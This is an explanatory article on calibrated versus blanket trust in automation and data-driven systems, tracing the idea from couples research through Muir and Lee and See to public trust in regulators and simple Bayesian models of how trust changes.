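# Calibrated trust and blanket trust in technology: what they mean for public acceptance of data-driven systems, and how well-founded trust is built

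## What do calibrated trust and blanket trust mean?

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how trustworthy something is for a particular task. Someone with calibrated trust in a weather forecast relies on it heavily for tomorrow and lightly for the week after next. Blanket trust is trust in a system or institution as a whole, regardless of the task or the evidence. The distinction developed in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It now also appears in debates about data-driven systems, which use collected data to produce outputs or decisions and range from linked government records to AI models.

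The standard account is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by University of Iowa engineers John D. Lee and Katrina A. See. It opens with examples of too much trust and too little. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

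### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. According to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025), this is the most common definition in research on trust in AI. Under this definition, people have little need of trust if they can check every output before acting on it, which removes the uncertainty, or if they lose nothing by an error, which removes the vulnerability. Calling trust an attitude places it between what people believe about a system and what they then do.

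Trustworthiness is how far a person, organisation or system deserves trust in a given matter. The matter needs specifying because trust usually has three parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*: A trusts B to do X. For example, someone can trust their dentist to treat their teeth without having a view on the dentist's driving. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes actual from perceived trustworthiness. Engineers can make a system safe and reliable, but they cannot program trust, which people form from whatever cues they happen to see.

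Reliance means using a system or following its output. It often goes along with trust, but Lee and See point out that operators may trust a controller and intend to use it, yet not have time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust highly.

Public acceptance is people's willingness to use, permit or tolerate a technology, including one they did not choose. Emily S. Rempel, Barnett and Durrant (2018) warn in *Public engagement with UK government data science* that being well informed does not automatically lead to acceptance. People can also tolerate much that they do not trust.

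Trustworthiness, trust, reliance and acceptance can each occur without the other three. Suppose an electronic board at a bus stop shows the minutes until the next bus. If it is accurate to the minute, but passengers distrust it because the previous one was useless, ignore it and want the council to take it away, it is trustworthy and nothing more. Now suppose the board has broken and shows nonsense. A man who drives to work trusts it, but he never looks at it and has signed a petition against it because of the cost. A woman without a phone thinks the board is rubbish and signed the same petition, but it is dark and she has nothing else to go by, so she relies on it to decide whether to wait or walk. A retired neighbour who never takes the bus accepts the board, in that he does not mind it being there, but he has no opinion about its accuracy.

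The woman distrusts the board, meaning that she confidently expects it to be wrong, while the neighbour has little confidence either way. Calling them both "untrusting" would hide this difference. Scharowski and colleagues found the same split when they had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and fill in the field's most common trust questionnaire. The answers fitted two factors, trust and distrust, better than a single scale running from one to the other. Distrust can be the correct response if the system is bad enough.

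Some philosophers would object to most of this vocabulary. On an influential view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Annette Baier, trust is something that can be betrayed. An alarm clock that fails to ring only disappoints its owner, who relied on it but never trusted it. By that standard, trust in a machine is a confusion. Everett and colleagues grant that this may be right, but reply that people still treat AI systems as things they can trust, and that psychologists have to explain why. Lee and See answer that automation has no intentions of its own but carries those of the designers who built it for a purpose. This second answer seems more useful for public systems, because a claimant whom a benefits system treats unfairly can feel betrayed by the agency that runs it.

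### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe well-placed trust with a simple diagram. The horizontal axis is the capability of the automation, which they also label trustworthiness. The vertical axis is a person's trust. Along the diagonal the two match, and trust there is calibrated. Above the diagonal lies overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do and people use it for things it does badly. Below lies undertrust, where people leave a capable system unused. (Lee and See wrote "distrust" for the lower region. "Undertrust", the word in Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, is better, since someone can undertrust a system without expecting any harm from it.)

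Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's capability, so a trust score means little on its own. A score of seven out of ten could be undertrust or overtrust, depending on how good the system is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes this point against studies that only ask people how much they trust a system overall.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of trustworthiness. Someone who rates their trust in every navigation app between six and seven out of ten, however good or bad the app is, has low resolution. In the diagram, a wide range of capability then maps onto a narrow range of trust. This person's trust is well calibrated for apps that deserve about six and a half, but too low for better apps and too high for worse ones.

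Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function, component or occasion instead of the whole system. Lee and See distinguish functional specificity, which is high when people trust one mode of a machine and not another, from temporal specificity, which is high when their trust changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment. There is some evidence that people can achieve functional specificity. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Those operators could watch which part of the plant failed, but most users of a data-driven system cannot do the same. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to lawyers who use AI, arguing that they should verify output in proportion to the task and the tool, which requires knowing the tool's weaknesses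 task by task.

In these terms, blanket trust lacks specificity and does not change with the evidence. It overlaps with overtrust but is not the same, because blanket trust in a system that does everything well would match the system's capabilities, though only by luck and only until the system changed.

### A benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office handles 1,000 claims a month. Of these, 900 are routine renewals for households whose circumstances haven't changed. The other 100 are unusual, such as a claim from someone with irregular pay from three jobs or for a child who spends half the week with each parent. A data-driven system proposes a decision on every claim, and it is right on 98% of the renewals and 60% of the unusual claims. An officer working by hand takes half an hour per claim. Officers are right on 97% of the renewals, where they make mistakes because the work is dull,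 and on 90% of the unusual claims.

| What the office does | Errors in renewals | Errors in unusual cases | All errors | Officers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket trust: accepts every proposal | 18 | 40 | 58 | 0 |
| Blanket rejection: works every claim by hand | 27 | 10 | 37 | 500 |
| Calibrated trust: accepts renewals, works unusual cases by hand | 18 | 10 | 28 | 50 |

The system is right on 94.2% of all claims. An officer who trusts it "about 94%" is therefore calibrated for the system as a whole, but because her trust has low specificity, she overtrusts it by 34 percentage points on unusual cases. Under blanket trust, 40 of the 58 errors fall on the tenth of claimants with complicated lives, and an office that looked only at the average would not notice this.

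Blanket rejection protects most of those people, but it takes 500 hours of work a month, and everybody waits longer for their money. In this example it also produces more errors on renewals, though that depends on the numbers. If officers got 99% of renewals right by hand, rejection would lead to 19 errors in all, compared with 28 under calibrated trust, and the office would have to decide whether nine fewer errors were worth 450 hours of work. Calibrated trust means that the people making that decision know the right figures, but it does not make the decision for them.

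Calibrated trust is also harder than the table suggests. Officers have to recognise an unusual case even when it looks like a renewal. And if the benefit rules change in April while the system still follows the old ones, the 98% is out of date. Officers then need enough temporal specificity, meaning trust that responds to changes in the system over time, to rely on it less until someone has fixed it.

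Caseworkers can struggle to calibrate their trust in a chatbot. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about the rules for food stamps. These caseworkers advise claimants and do not decide claims. Some worked unaided, while others saw a suggestion with each question from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at between 53% and 100%. Unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right, and those with the best chatbots got 76%. But on the easier questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, because caseworkers accepted wrong answers they would mostly have avoided alone. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they got only 65% of the harder questions right, because they kept rejecting correct suggestions. Their estimates of the chatbot's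 accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation).

So the caseworkers relied on the same kind of tool both too much and too little. This does not establish that they also overtrusted and undertrusted it. The experiment recorded their answers, and Gosciak and colleagues interpreted the rejection of good advice as a lack of trust. They had also asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other outside tools, which left them little to check a suggestion against. Caseworkers who can consult the policy manual might do better.

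### Why "more trust" is the wrong goal

In her June 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. She answered the common claim that trust has declined and ought to be rebuilt by saying that "more trust is not an intelligent aim", and mentioned the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings.

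Suppose the officers in the benefits office start out rejecting everything, and the managers run a campaign that persuades them to accept everything. The hours fall from 500 to zero and errors in renewals fall from 27 to 18, but errors in unusual cases rise from 10 to 40. Anyone who measured the campaign by the level of trust would still call it a success, because trust went up.

It is also easy to raise trust in ways that have no bearing on whether a system deserves it. Lee and See cite studies in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and in which cool colours and a balanced layout induced trust in a computer interface. Their first recommendation to designers is therefore to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Everett and colleagues worry that when their own discipline finds that some feature raises trust in AI, readers can easily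 take the finding as advice to add the feature.

Lowering trust is not a better goal than raising it. The caseworkers who turned down a perfect chatbot needed to trust it more. When a system is good and people trust it too little, calibrating their trust means raising it, but someone first has to establish that the system is good.

### Competence and good intentions

Counting errors measures competence, which is only part of trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two clear conditions for a trustworthy person: they must be competent to do what they are trusted to do, and willing to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether the willingness has to come from goodwill, moral commitment or something else. For machines, Lee and See list three bases of trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Everett and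 colleagues distinguish performance trust from moral trust. Their example is autonomous weapons, which might be more efficient than soldiers but which people strongly distrust, largely because they see them as less moral.

A system can therefore earn trust on one count and not the other. Suppose next year's version of the benefits system gets 99% of claims right, but the agency has quietly begun passing claimants' addresses to debt collectors. A claimant could sensibly trust it to work out her award but not trust it with her address. A charity's advice tool might be the reverse, with volunteers who only want to help and answers that are wrong a third of the time. Since software has no motives, the question about intentions is about the people behind it, and the public's view of them can differ from its view of what they produce. The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Levels of Public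 Trust* cautions against confusing the two, because people may trust the evidence from a study without trusting the person who presents it.

Intentions are harder than error rates to place on the horizontal axis of Lee and See's diagram. This reflects a more general difficulty, because trust can be calibrated only if someone can find out how trustworthy the system really is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this is possible only for well-defined problems, which have a knowable right answer and a stable benchmark. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. But the path has no trees to shelter under, and she slips in the rain and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's distances was perfectly calibrated, but it didn't help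 her decide whether to walk on at all or wait for the fog to lift. Benk and Sokol object only to using calibration as a general account of good decisions with AI. Calibration suits a routine renewal well, because the rules fix what the household should get. Whether an office should hand its claims to a machine at all is much more like the hiker's question.

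## Where did the idea of calibrated trust come from?

The word "calibration" came into research on trust from engineering. Lee and See credit it to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir, who studied people supervising automatic machinery, and to a 1994 paper that Lee wrote with Neville Moray. But Muir took much of her account of what trust consists of from psychologists who studied couples. In the early 2000s, researchers who asked the British public about safety regulators developed a related idea, which they called "critical trust".

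### Trust between partners

John K. Rempel, John G. Holmes and Mark P. Zanna published *Trust in Close Relationships* in 1985. Forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel recalled that earlier researchers had largely treated trust as a trait that people bring to their dealings with others in general. He and his co-authors argued that people may start out trusting or suspicious, but the trust they end up with belongs to the particular relationship, so a man who trusts hardly anyone may trust his wife completely.

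Calibrated trust depends on trust being more than a personality trait. Otherwise, a person would trust an honest partner and a liar equally, and that level of trust could be right for at most one of them.

The 1985 theory divides trust into predictability, dependability and faith. Predictability rests on past behaviour. Suppose Maria's husband has collected their daughter from school on time every Tuesday for two years, so Maria expects him to do so this Tuesday. Dependability is a belief about someone's character. Maria thinks her husband keeps his promises, so she would trust him to take her mother to hospital, which he has never had to do. Faith, in the theory, allows people to "go beyond the available evidence". Maria feels sure that her husband would look after her if she fell seriously ill in twenty years' time, although nothing has happened yet that could show it. The three develop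 in that order, as a couple move from knowing each other's habits to feeling secure about each other's motives.

The three psychologists wrote a questionnaire called the Trust Scale to measure the components. It has 17 items scored from −3 to 3, according to the University of Salford's *Trust Scale* page. A later version, the *Trust Scale* of Rempel and Holmes (1986), has 18 statements, six for each component, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For example, "My partner behaves in a consistent manner" counts towards predictability. Some statements are negative, so agreeing with them lowers the total score, which ranges from 18 to 126.

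In the 1985 survey, answers from a varied sample of established couples were consistent with three distinct components of trust. Love and happiness were closely linked to faith, and to the belief that both partners were in the relationship for its own sake. Women seemed to have more integrated views of their relationships than men did, and among women all three components were strongly related to one another. People also tended to see their own motives as less self-centred than their partner's.

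John Rempel now calls this study "seriously under-powered", meaning it had too few participants to give reliable results, and advises readers to treat its findings as preliminary. Vaughn (2011), in *The Constructs of Trust in Close Interpersonal Relationships*, has since found the same three components in a larger sample of 605 people, from undergraduates to pensioners in long relationships. (A fourth, which she named "benevolence", emerged when she added a second questionnaire.) This supports the division into components, the part Muir borrowed.

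The Trust Scale doesn't measure whether a partner deserves the trust. A woman whose husband has kept his word for thirty years and a woman whose husband secretly has a second family might both score 120. This hardly matters in a study of how couples feel about each other, but assessing calibration also requires measuring how trustworthy the trusted person or thing is.

### From partners to machines

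Reliability is easier to measure in a machine than in a person. An engineer can count how often a pump delivers the right amount of milk, and an experimenter can make it fail on purpose. In 1975, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might shape how people deal with automation, much as it shapes how they deal with each other. Muir worked out what such trust might consist of in papers published in 1987 and 1994.

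*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes how Muir combined the 1985 theory of trust between partners with the sociologist Bernard Barber's 1983 description of trust as a set of expectations. According to Barber, people expect the natural and moral order to persist, and they expect those who hold a role to be technically competent at it. They also expect others to meet their fiduciary responsibilities, which means putting someone else's interests before their own when duty requires it. For example, a patient expects a surgeon to operate competently and not to recommend an operation just for the fee.

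Muir made a grid with Barber's expectations as rows and the three components from the 1985 theory as columns, and worded the cells in general terms. The table below fills in two of her rows with invented examples about an automatic milk pump. Because a pump has no duties, the second row is about the company that makes it.

| Expectation | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
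| Technical competence | The pump has kept to its set rate all week | It is a sound machine | It will cope with conditions that nobody has tried yet |
| Responsibility | The makers have reported every fault so far | They are honest people | They will go on reporting faults even when it costs them money |

For machines, Muir took dependability to mean how far operators can rely on the machine as a whole rather than on particular parts of it. She took faith to mean the expectation that the machine will perform in situations the operator has not seen.

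An operator's expectations of a machine can be calibrated even if the machine is inaccurate. If a pump always delivers 5% too little, an operator who knows this can set it slightly higher and rely on it. A pump that sometimes delivers 5% too much and sometimes 5% too little is harder to use, even though its average is correct.

### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the model in two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators controlled a partly automatic process and then filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted it. Jieun Lee, who later rebuilt the plant on a laptop, describes how the task worked. Raw milk flowed from a vat to a heater, and a valve then sorted it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius went to the output vat. Hotter milk had burned and was discarded, while cooler milk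 returned to the start. The operator tried to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible, and could either run the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

Operators' overall trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Responsibility mattered less, as Muir and Moray had expected. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that did not affect the performance of the whole system. Lower trust after such a fault was poorly calibrated if operators were rating the whole plant, which worked as well as before, but reasonable if they were rating only the faulty part.

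Ratings of faith were the best predictor of overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and finally predictability. This surprised the experimenters, who had expected trust to develop in the same order as in couples, with predictability first and faith last. The reason may be that someone new to a plant has no record to judge it by, and so has little except faith to go on. If this pattern held generally, people would begin with something close to blanket trust and become more discriminating with practice.

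Later experiments give little support to this idea. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, a larger group than in the original, and found that dependability was the best predictor throughout. She got a similar result from a second group, all engineering students, except that faith was a better predictor when they understood how all of the plant's subsystems worked. So faith in a machine may sometimes come from understanding it. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to replicate *Trust in automation. Part II*, and that attempt failed. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) called for further attempts in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* and used the same task again.

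Twelve students are still not many, and they had grown up surrounded by automation. They also left the pump on automatic more often than the original operators had. Both results may be right for their own time, but the samples are too small to be confident about the order in which trust in machines develops.

### What faults do to trust

John D. Lee and Moray also used a process-control task in a 1992 experiment on how operators respond when automation goes wrong. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then recovered while the fault continued, but not to its previous level.

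The machine had not improved, so its performance alone does not seem to explain this recovery in trust. The operators may have learned what the fault did and how to work around it, which would have made the machine more useful to them than when the fault was new. If so, their trust was responding to evidence about what they and the machine could achieve together.

Trust can recover fully in other settings. *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) studied cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. These requests lowered drivers' trust only briefly, and their trust continued to rise as they experienced more error-free driving. By then, "trust calibration" was an established term in research on automated driving, with the same meaning as in Lee and See's review.

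Lee and Moray's 1994 paper dealt with operators' self-confidence, which matters when inferring trust from behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic pump and still switch it off because she thinks she can do better by hand. Someone who saw only that she switched it off would conclude that she trusted the pump too little, when she might instead be overestimating herself.

Lee and Moray also adapted Muir's components, changing predictability to performance, dependability to process and faith to purpose. Lee and See later adopted these as the three bases of trust, so the standard account of trust in automation still draws on a theory about couples. Lee and Moray's version appeared in 1992, before Muir and Moray's experiments were published, although Muir and Moray had done their work earlier.

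### Critical trust in regulators

Unlike the operators of the simulated plant, who could watch the milk, most people never see a safety regulator at work. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, paid for research into whether the public trusted it anyway. According to HSE's *Perceptions of and trust in the Health and Safety Executive*, the researchers began with open-ended discussions and used what they learned to design a survey of a larger sample, stratified to cover different parts of the population.

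EHS Today's *Britain's Occupational Safety Agency Trusted as Risk Regulator* (2003) reported that trust in the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was high compared with other regulators. Most people had heard of HSE but knew little about what it did, apart from some awareness of its inspections and investigations. They trusted it largely because they thought it was independent of vested interests and cared about workers and the public.

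In Barber's terms, the public's trust in HSE depended heavily on responsibility, whereas operators' trust in the pump had depended mostly on competence. People in the survey wanted HSE to be effective, but few knew enough about its work to judge whether it was.

Walls, Pidgeon, Weyman and Horlick-Jones developed the idea of critical trust from this research in 2004. They drew on 30 focus groups and compared HSE with the Railways Inspectorate. The two bodies were institutionally related, but participants saw them as quite separate and trusted them in very different ways. Walls and colleagues concluded that "trusting" and "not trusting" were too crude to describe these views, because participants considered several things together, including what they thought each organisation was for and what kind of risk it dealt with.

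For example, participants complained that HSE was underfunded, that it reacted to problems too late and that some of its rules were petty. When the researchers asked what HSE should do more of, the participants' first choice was to give it more resources. They also wanted random yearly inspections, and fines that rose with a company's wealth. People who had dismissed HSE would be unlikely to want to give it more money and tougher powers. Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls (2007), in *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions*, later worked towards a general model of this combination of reliance and doubt.

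Critical trust, like calibrated trust, allows people to trust an organisation in some matters and not in others. But critical trust describes people's attitude, whether or not that attitude is correct. The research for HSE measured what the public thought of the regulator, so HSE would have scored just as high whether it was preventing many accidents or few. Someone who complains about a hopeless regulator but still relies on it for their safety has critical trust in it, but trusts it too much.

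Trust in institutions may also be harder to divide into parts than trust in machines. For *Tangled Webs of Trust*, Hawkins (2024) interviewed people about the regulation of fracking in the UK. She distinguishes trust in a regulator's ability to protect the public from trust in its willingness to do so, which is close to Barber's distinction between competence and responsibility. But she found that trust in individual officials, in their institution and in the wider political system affected one another, and she argues that they cannot be separated. If she is right, a resident who distrusts politicians may also have less trust in the inspector of the local well, however good the inspector is.

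### Which Rempel?

Some people link the phrase "calibrated trust" to "Rempel and colleagues", which could refer to either of two unrelated groups of authors. One group is John Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. John Rempel's 2025 account of his work does not use the word "calibrated", although he includes self-driving cars and artificial intelligence among the things people can trust.

The other group is Emily S. Rempel, Barnett and Durrant, who wrote a 2018 paper on public engagement with government data science. The body of the paper doesn't use "calibrated" either. It uses the phrase "contingencies of trust", which builds on Walls and colleagues' finding that people's views of government agencies are vague and change with events. On this view, trust depends on the particular organisation, its history and recent events.

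One of their examples is a 2014 public consultation about linking government records. Participants trusted the government's intentions more than those of commercial companies, but worried that departments would lose or sell personal data. In another study they cite, people who believed more strongly that the public can make a difference trusted genetic science more and government less. A single question about trust in "the authorities" would not have shown this difference.

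Contingent trust can still be badly calibrated. Suppose a newspaper reports that one department has leaked its database, and readers respond by trusting every department less. Their trust has changed with events, but it is now too low for departments with good security. To calibrate it, they would have to find out which departments those are.

Lee and See's review may have contributed to the confusion, because they quote the 1985 definition of trust only a few pages before they discuss calibration. But they credit calibration to Muir and to Lee and Moray, who are the right sources to cite for the idea. The three components that Muir adapted come from John Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. Emily Rempel and her co-authors are the right source for "contingencies of trust", which they took from Walls and colleagues.

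## How do good and bad considerations add up to a level of trust?

People rarely trust a person, machine or institution for a single reason. Their trust depends on the good and bad experiences they have had with it and the good and bad things they have heard about it. On one view, good considerations raise the level of trust, bad ones lower it, and the level can always change. For example, a customer can trust her bank a good deal while still holding last year's lost transfer against it.

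This view fits well with calibration, since trust that changes with the evidence can come to match how much the trusted person or system deserves. But research on couples suggests that people also interpret the evidence to suit the trust they already have.

### Security and doubt

In a 1989 chapter, the psychologists John G. Holmes and John K. Rempel described trust between partners as a balance between security and doubt. The balance can shift gradually, but they argued that the experience of trusting changes at "tipping points". As Rempel explains it, people with high trust feel almost no doubt. If doubt grows until good outcomes no longer seem certain, they pass into medium trust, where they cannot put their doubts aside. Beyond a second tipping point, trust is low, doubt is normal, and people are suspicious and watchful.

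Suppose Anna's husband says he has to work late. If her trust is high, she starts dinner without him and thinks no more about it. If it is medium, she believes him but notices that this is the third time this month. If it is low, she rings his office to check whether he is there.

Holmes and Rempel tested whether trust affects how people interpret a partner's behaviour. They asked 82 established couples to discuss a difficult issue in their relationship. Before the discussion, a third of the couples recalled a time when they had resolved a problem and their partner had responded to their needs. Another third recalled a time when their partner had let them down. The rest, the control group, thought about the issue they were going to discuss. Each partner then watched a recording of the discussion alone and rated the moments that had affected them, from negative to positive. For the analysis,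 the psychologists split the couples into thirds by trust score.

High-trust couples gave the most positive ratings overall, and they were most positive after recalling a disappointment. According to Rempel, this is because they fitted the bad memory into a favourable picture of the whole relationship.

Medium-trust couples were fairly satisfied with their relationships, yet rated their discussions about as negatively as low-trust couples did. The ones who had recalled a good experience rated their partner's behaviour more favourably than the control group did, but their partner's motives less favourably. They seem to have noticed the kindness and wondered about the reason for it. Low-trust couples rated behaviour most negatively whatever they had recalled, although recalling a good experience improved their view of their partner's motives.

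With three kinds of recall and three levels of trust, each combination contained only about nine couples on average. The broad difference between high-trust couples and the rest is therefore more believable than the finer pattern.

A later study by Rempel, Ross and Holmes compared what 35 of these couples said aloud about each other with their private ratings. Medium-trust partners were the most critical aloud. Low-trust partners were much milder aloud but gave the most negative private ratings. Rempel suggests that medium-trust partners still hope to change things, while low-trust partners have given up, and that the same may be true of employees and citizens. He did not test this on citizens, but if he is right, a lack of complaints about a government computer system would be poor evidence that people trust it.

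In *Trust and partner-enhancing attributions in close relationships*, Miller and Rempel (2004) studied how trust changes over time. Seventy-five married couples filled in a trust questionnaire, discussed a recurring conflict and rated each other's behaviour and motives. About two years later, 54 of the couples filled in a trust questionnaire again, and 40 also watched and rated the recording of their earlier discussion. Spouses who had credited their partner with good motives tended to gain trust, and spouses with more trust tended to become more generous in judging their partner's motives. According to Rempel, changes in trust depended less on what had happened in the conflict than on what people concluded from it about their partner's motives.

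The follow-up missed 21 of the couples. If those were the unhappiest, the results may apply only to marriages that were going reasonably well. Still, the results suggest that two people can have the same experiences and weigh them differently.

### Keeping a tally

A formula can make the idea of a balance more precise. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna defined trust in 1985 in terms of the "subjective probability" that a person assigns to future events, so it is natural to represent trust as an estimated probability that things will go well.

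The Beta distribution is a standard tool for estimating an unknown probability. It is a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. In its simplest use, someone with no experience treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Each success then shifts the curve towards 1, and each failure shifts it towards 0. The average of the curve is:

estimated trust = (1 + good) / (2 + good + bad)

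Here, "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad experiences. Adding the extra 1 and 2 is the same as starting with one imagined success and one imagined failure, so estimated trust is 1/2 before any experience.

Suppose Ruth has used a pharmacy's app 20 times to order her mother's tablets. They came on time 18 times and late twice. Her estimated trust is 19/22, or 0.86. If she minds late deliveries so much that she counts each one five times, her two bad experiences count as ten, and her trust is 19/30, or 0.63. The weight of five is made up for this example.

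| Ruth's experience | Bad experiences count once | Bad experiences count five times |
|---|---|---|
| 18 good, 2 bad | 19/22 = 0.86 | 19/30 = 0.63 |
| One more good | 20/23 = 0.87 | 20/31 = 0.65 |
| One more bad | 19/23 = 0.83 | 19/35 = 0.54 |

With the heavier weight, one more success adds 0.01 to Ruth's trust, and one more failure removes 0.09. She would need a long run of punctual deliveries to make up for a single late one.

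The figure of 0.63 is too low as an estimate of how often the tablets arrive on time, because they have done so in 90% of cases. Her mother's need for the tablets is a good reason for Ruth to be careful, but she can take it into account without distorting the estimate. Suppose a late delivery is five times as bad as a punctual one is good. If the chance of a punctual delivery is 0.86 and the chance of a late one is 0.14, using the app is still worthwhile on average, because 0.86 is more than five times 0.14. If a late delivery were ten times as bad, she would do better to collect the tablets herself. She would trust the app equally in both cases but rely on it only in the first.

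The amount of evidence matters as well as the average. A neighbour who has had ten good deliveries and ten bad ones has an estimated trust of 11/22, or 0.50, the same as a newcomer who has never used the app. But the neighbour's curve is narrow, because she has good evidence that the app works about half the time, while the newcomer's is flat. One late delivery would lower the newcomer's estimated trust from 0.50 to 0.33, but the neighbour's only to 0.48.

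### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that technological and social changes "systematically destroy trust" in those who manage risks. His research on nuclear energy found that bad events affected people's reported trust much more than good events did, a pattern he called the asymmetry principle.

Some asymmetry would occur even if people weighed good and bad events equally. In the middle column of the table, Ruth's trust is already high, so one more success adds only 0.006, while one more failure removes 0.038, about six times as much. If she had started with 2 good experiences and 18 bad ones, a success would add 0.038 and a failure would remove only 0.006. Rempel gives a similar explanation for couples. People with high trust already expect their partner to behave well, so bad behaviour can lower their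 trust much further than good behaviour can raise it.

For this reason, a stronger reaction to bad news does not by itself show that people are biased. Their earlier views also matter. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) examined this in two surveys covering the nuclear power and food industries. People who distrusted the industry had less trust than others after both good and bad news, but this alone proves little because they had less trust to begin with. In the first survey, however, people with low trust in the nuclear industry also rated both good and bad news as less positive than people with high trust did, and they considered bad news more informative than good.

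In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. Bad events again affected trust more than good ones did. But most of the British public leaned against GM food, and people with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views.

This can produce an apparent asymmetry between good and bad news. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 70 oppose GM food and 30 support it. Opponents lower their trust in the regulator by one point after bad news and ignore good news, while supporters raise theirs by one point after good news and ignore bad news. Bad news then lowers the town's average trust by 0.7 points, and good news raises it by only 0.3. Bad news appears more than twice as powerful because more people respond to it, although everyone who responds to either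 kind of news changes their trust by one point.

That does not explain why Poortinga and Pidgeon found that bad events still had more effect than good ones among people with intermediate views. Someone whose trust is at 1/2 should move equally far in either direction if they give both kinds of event the same weight, so this is the study's best evidence that bad news counts for more. But this is only one survey, and having intermediate views on GM food is not quite the same as having medium trust in its regulators.

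When an organisation has lost the public's trust, many of its critics will therefore discount its good news, and even undecided people may focus more on its failures.

### What a tally leaves out

The Beta formula treats every experience as a separate test of one fixed success rate, which does not fit a serious betrayal. Suppose Anna's husband has kept 500 promises, and then she discovers he is having an affair. The formula would lower her estimated trust only to 501/503, which is still above 0.99. To bring it down to 1/2, she would have to count the affair as 500 broken promises.

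Rempel writes that infidelity, violence or a callously broken confidence can destroy even the highest trust at once, while single acts rarely build trust so dramatically. He also notes that once doubts take hold, people can reinterpret the past. Anna may have counted her husband's late nights at work in his favour, as a sign of hard work for the family. Now she counts them against him, so the balance changes by more than the one new event would account for.

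Simple counting also leaves out what an action reveals about motives. If a man drives his wife to the airport on his way to work, he has done her a favour. If he gets up at four in the morning to do it, the formula still counts one success, but the trip is better evidence that he cares. In *Commitment, Pro-Relationship Behavior, and Trust in Close Relationships*, Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) followed couples over time in two studies and found evidence that people came to trust partners whom they saw acting against their own immediate interests.

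Motives may matter most after trust has broken down. In a 2024 study, Knox and Rempel asked people to recall how they had rebuilt trust after a betrayal. Actions that showed commitment to the relationship predicted rebuilt trust better than apologies or extreme consistency did. If trust were just a count of successes, consistency should have been a stronger predictor. But participants may have misremembered how they reconciled.

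In the GM food survey, making biotechnology companies liable for any damage was one of the most important conditions for maintaining trust in regulation. Liability gives even a company with no goodwill a reason to be careful, which may be why it reassures people who doubt the company's motives.

The formula's starting point is also questionable. If partners began at 1/2 and built up trust through experience, new couples should trust each other less than long-established ones. *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships* (Campbell and Camanto, 2025) compared 387 people in relationships of under six months with 460 people in relationships of over five years. Trust was high in both groups, and slightly higher in the new relationships.

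Campbell and Camanto did not follow the same couples over time, so part of the explanation may be that couples who lose trust split up and never reach five years. They also suggest that the questionnaire measures how comfortable people are with their present vulnerability but not how great that vulnerability is, which they call "depth of trust". A woman who lends her new boyfriend a spare key and a woman who shares a mortgage with her husband could both score six out of seven, but the second woman has much more to lose.

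The formula can also describe someone who starts out trusting. If she begins as if she had already had nine successes and one failure, her initial trust is 0.9. The more experiences she imagines, the more slowly her trust changes. With these ten, 20 system failures in a row lower her trust to 0.3. Someone who begins as if she had had 900 successes and 100 failures also starts at 0.9, but the same 20 failures lower her trust only to 0.88. This is close to blanket trust, because the evidence hardly affects it.

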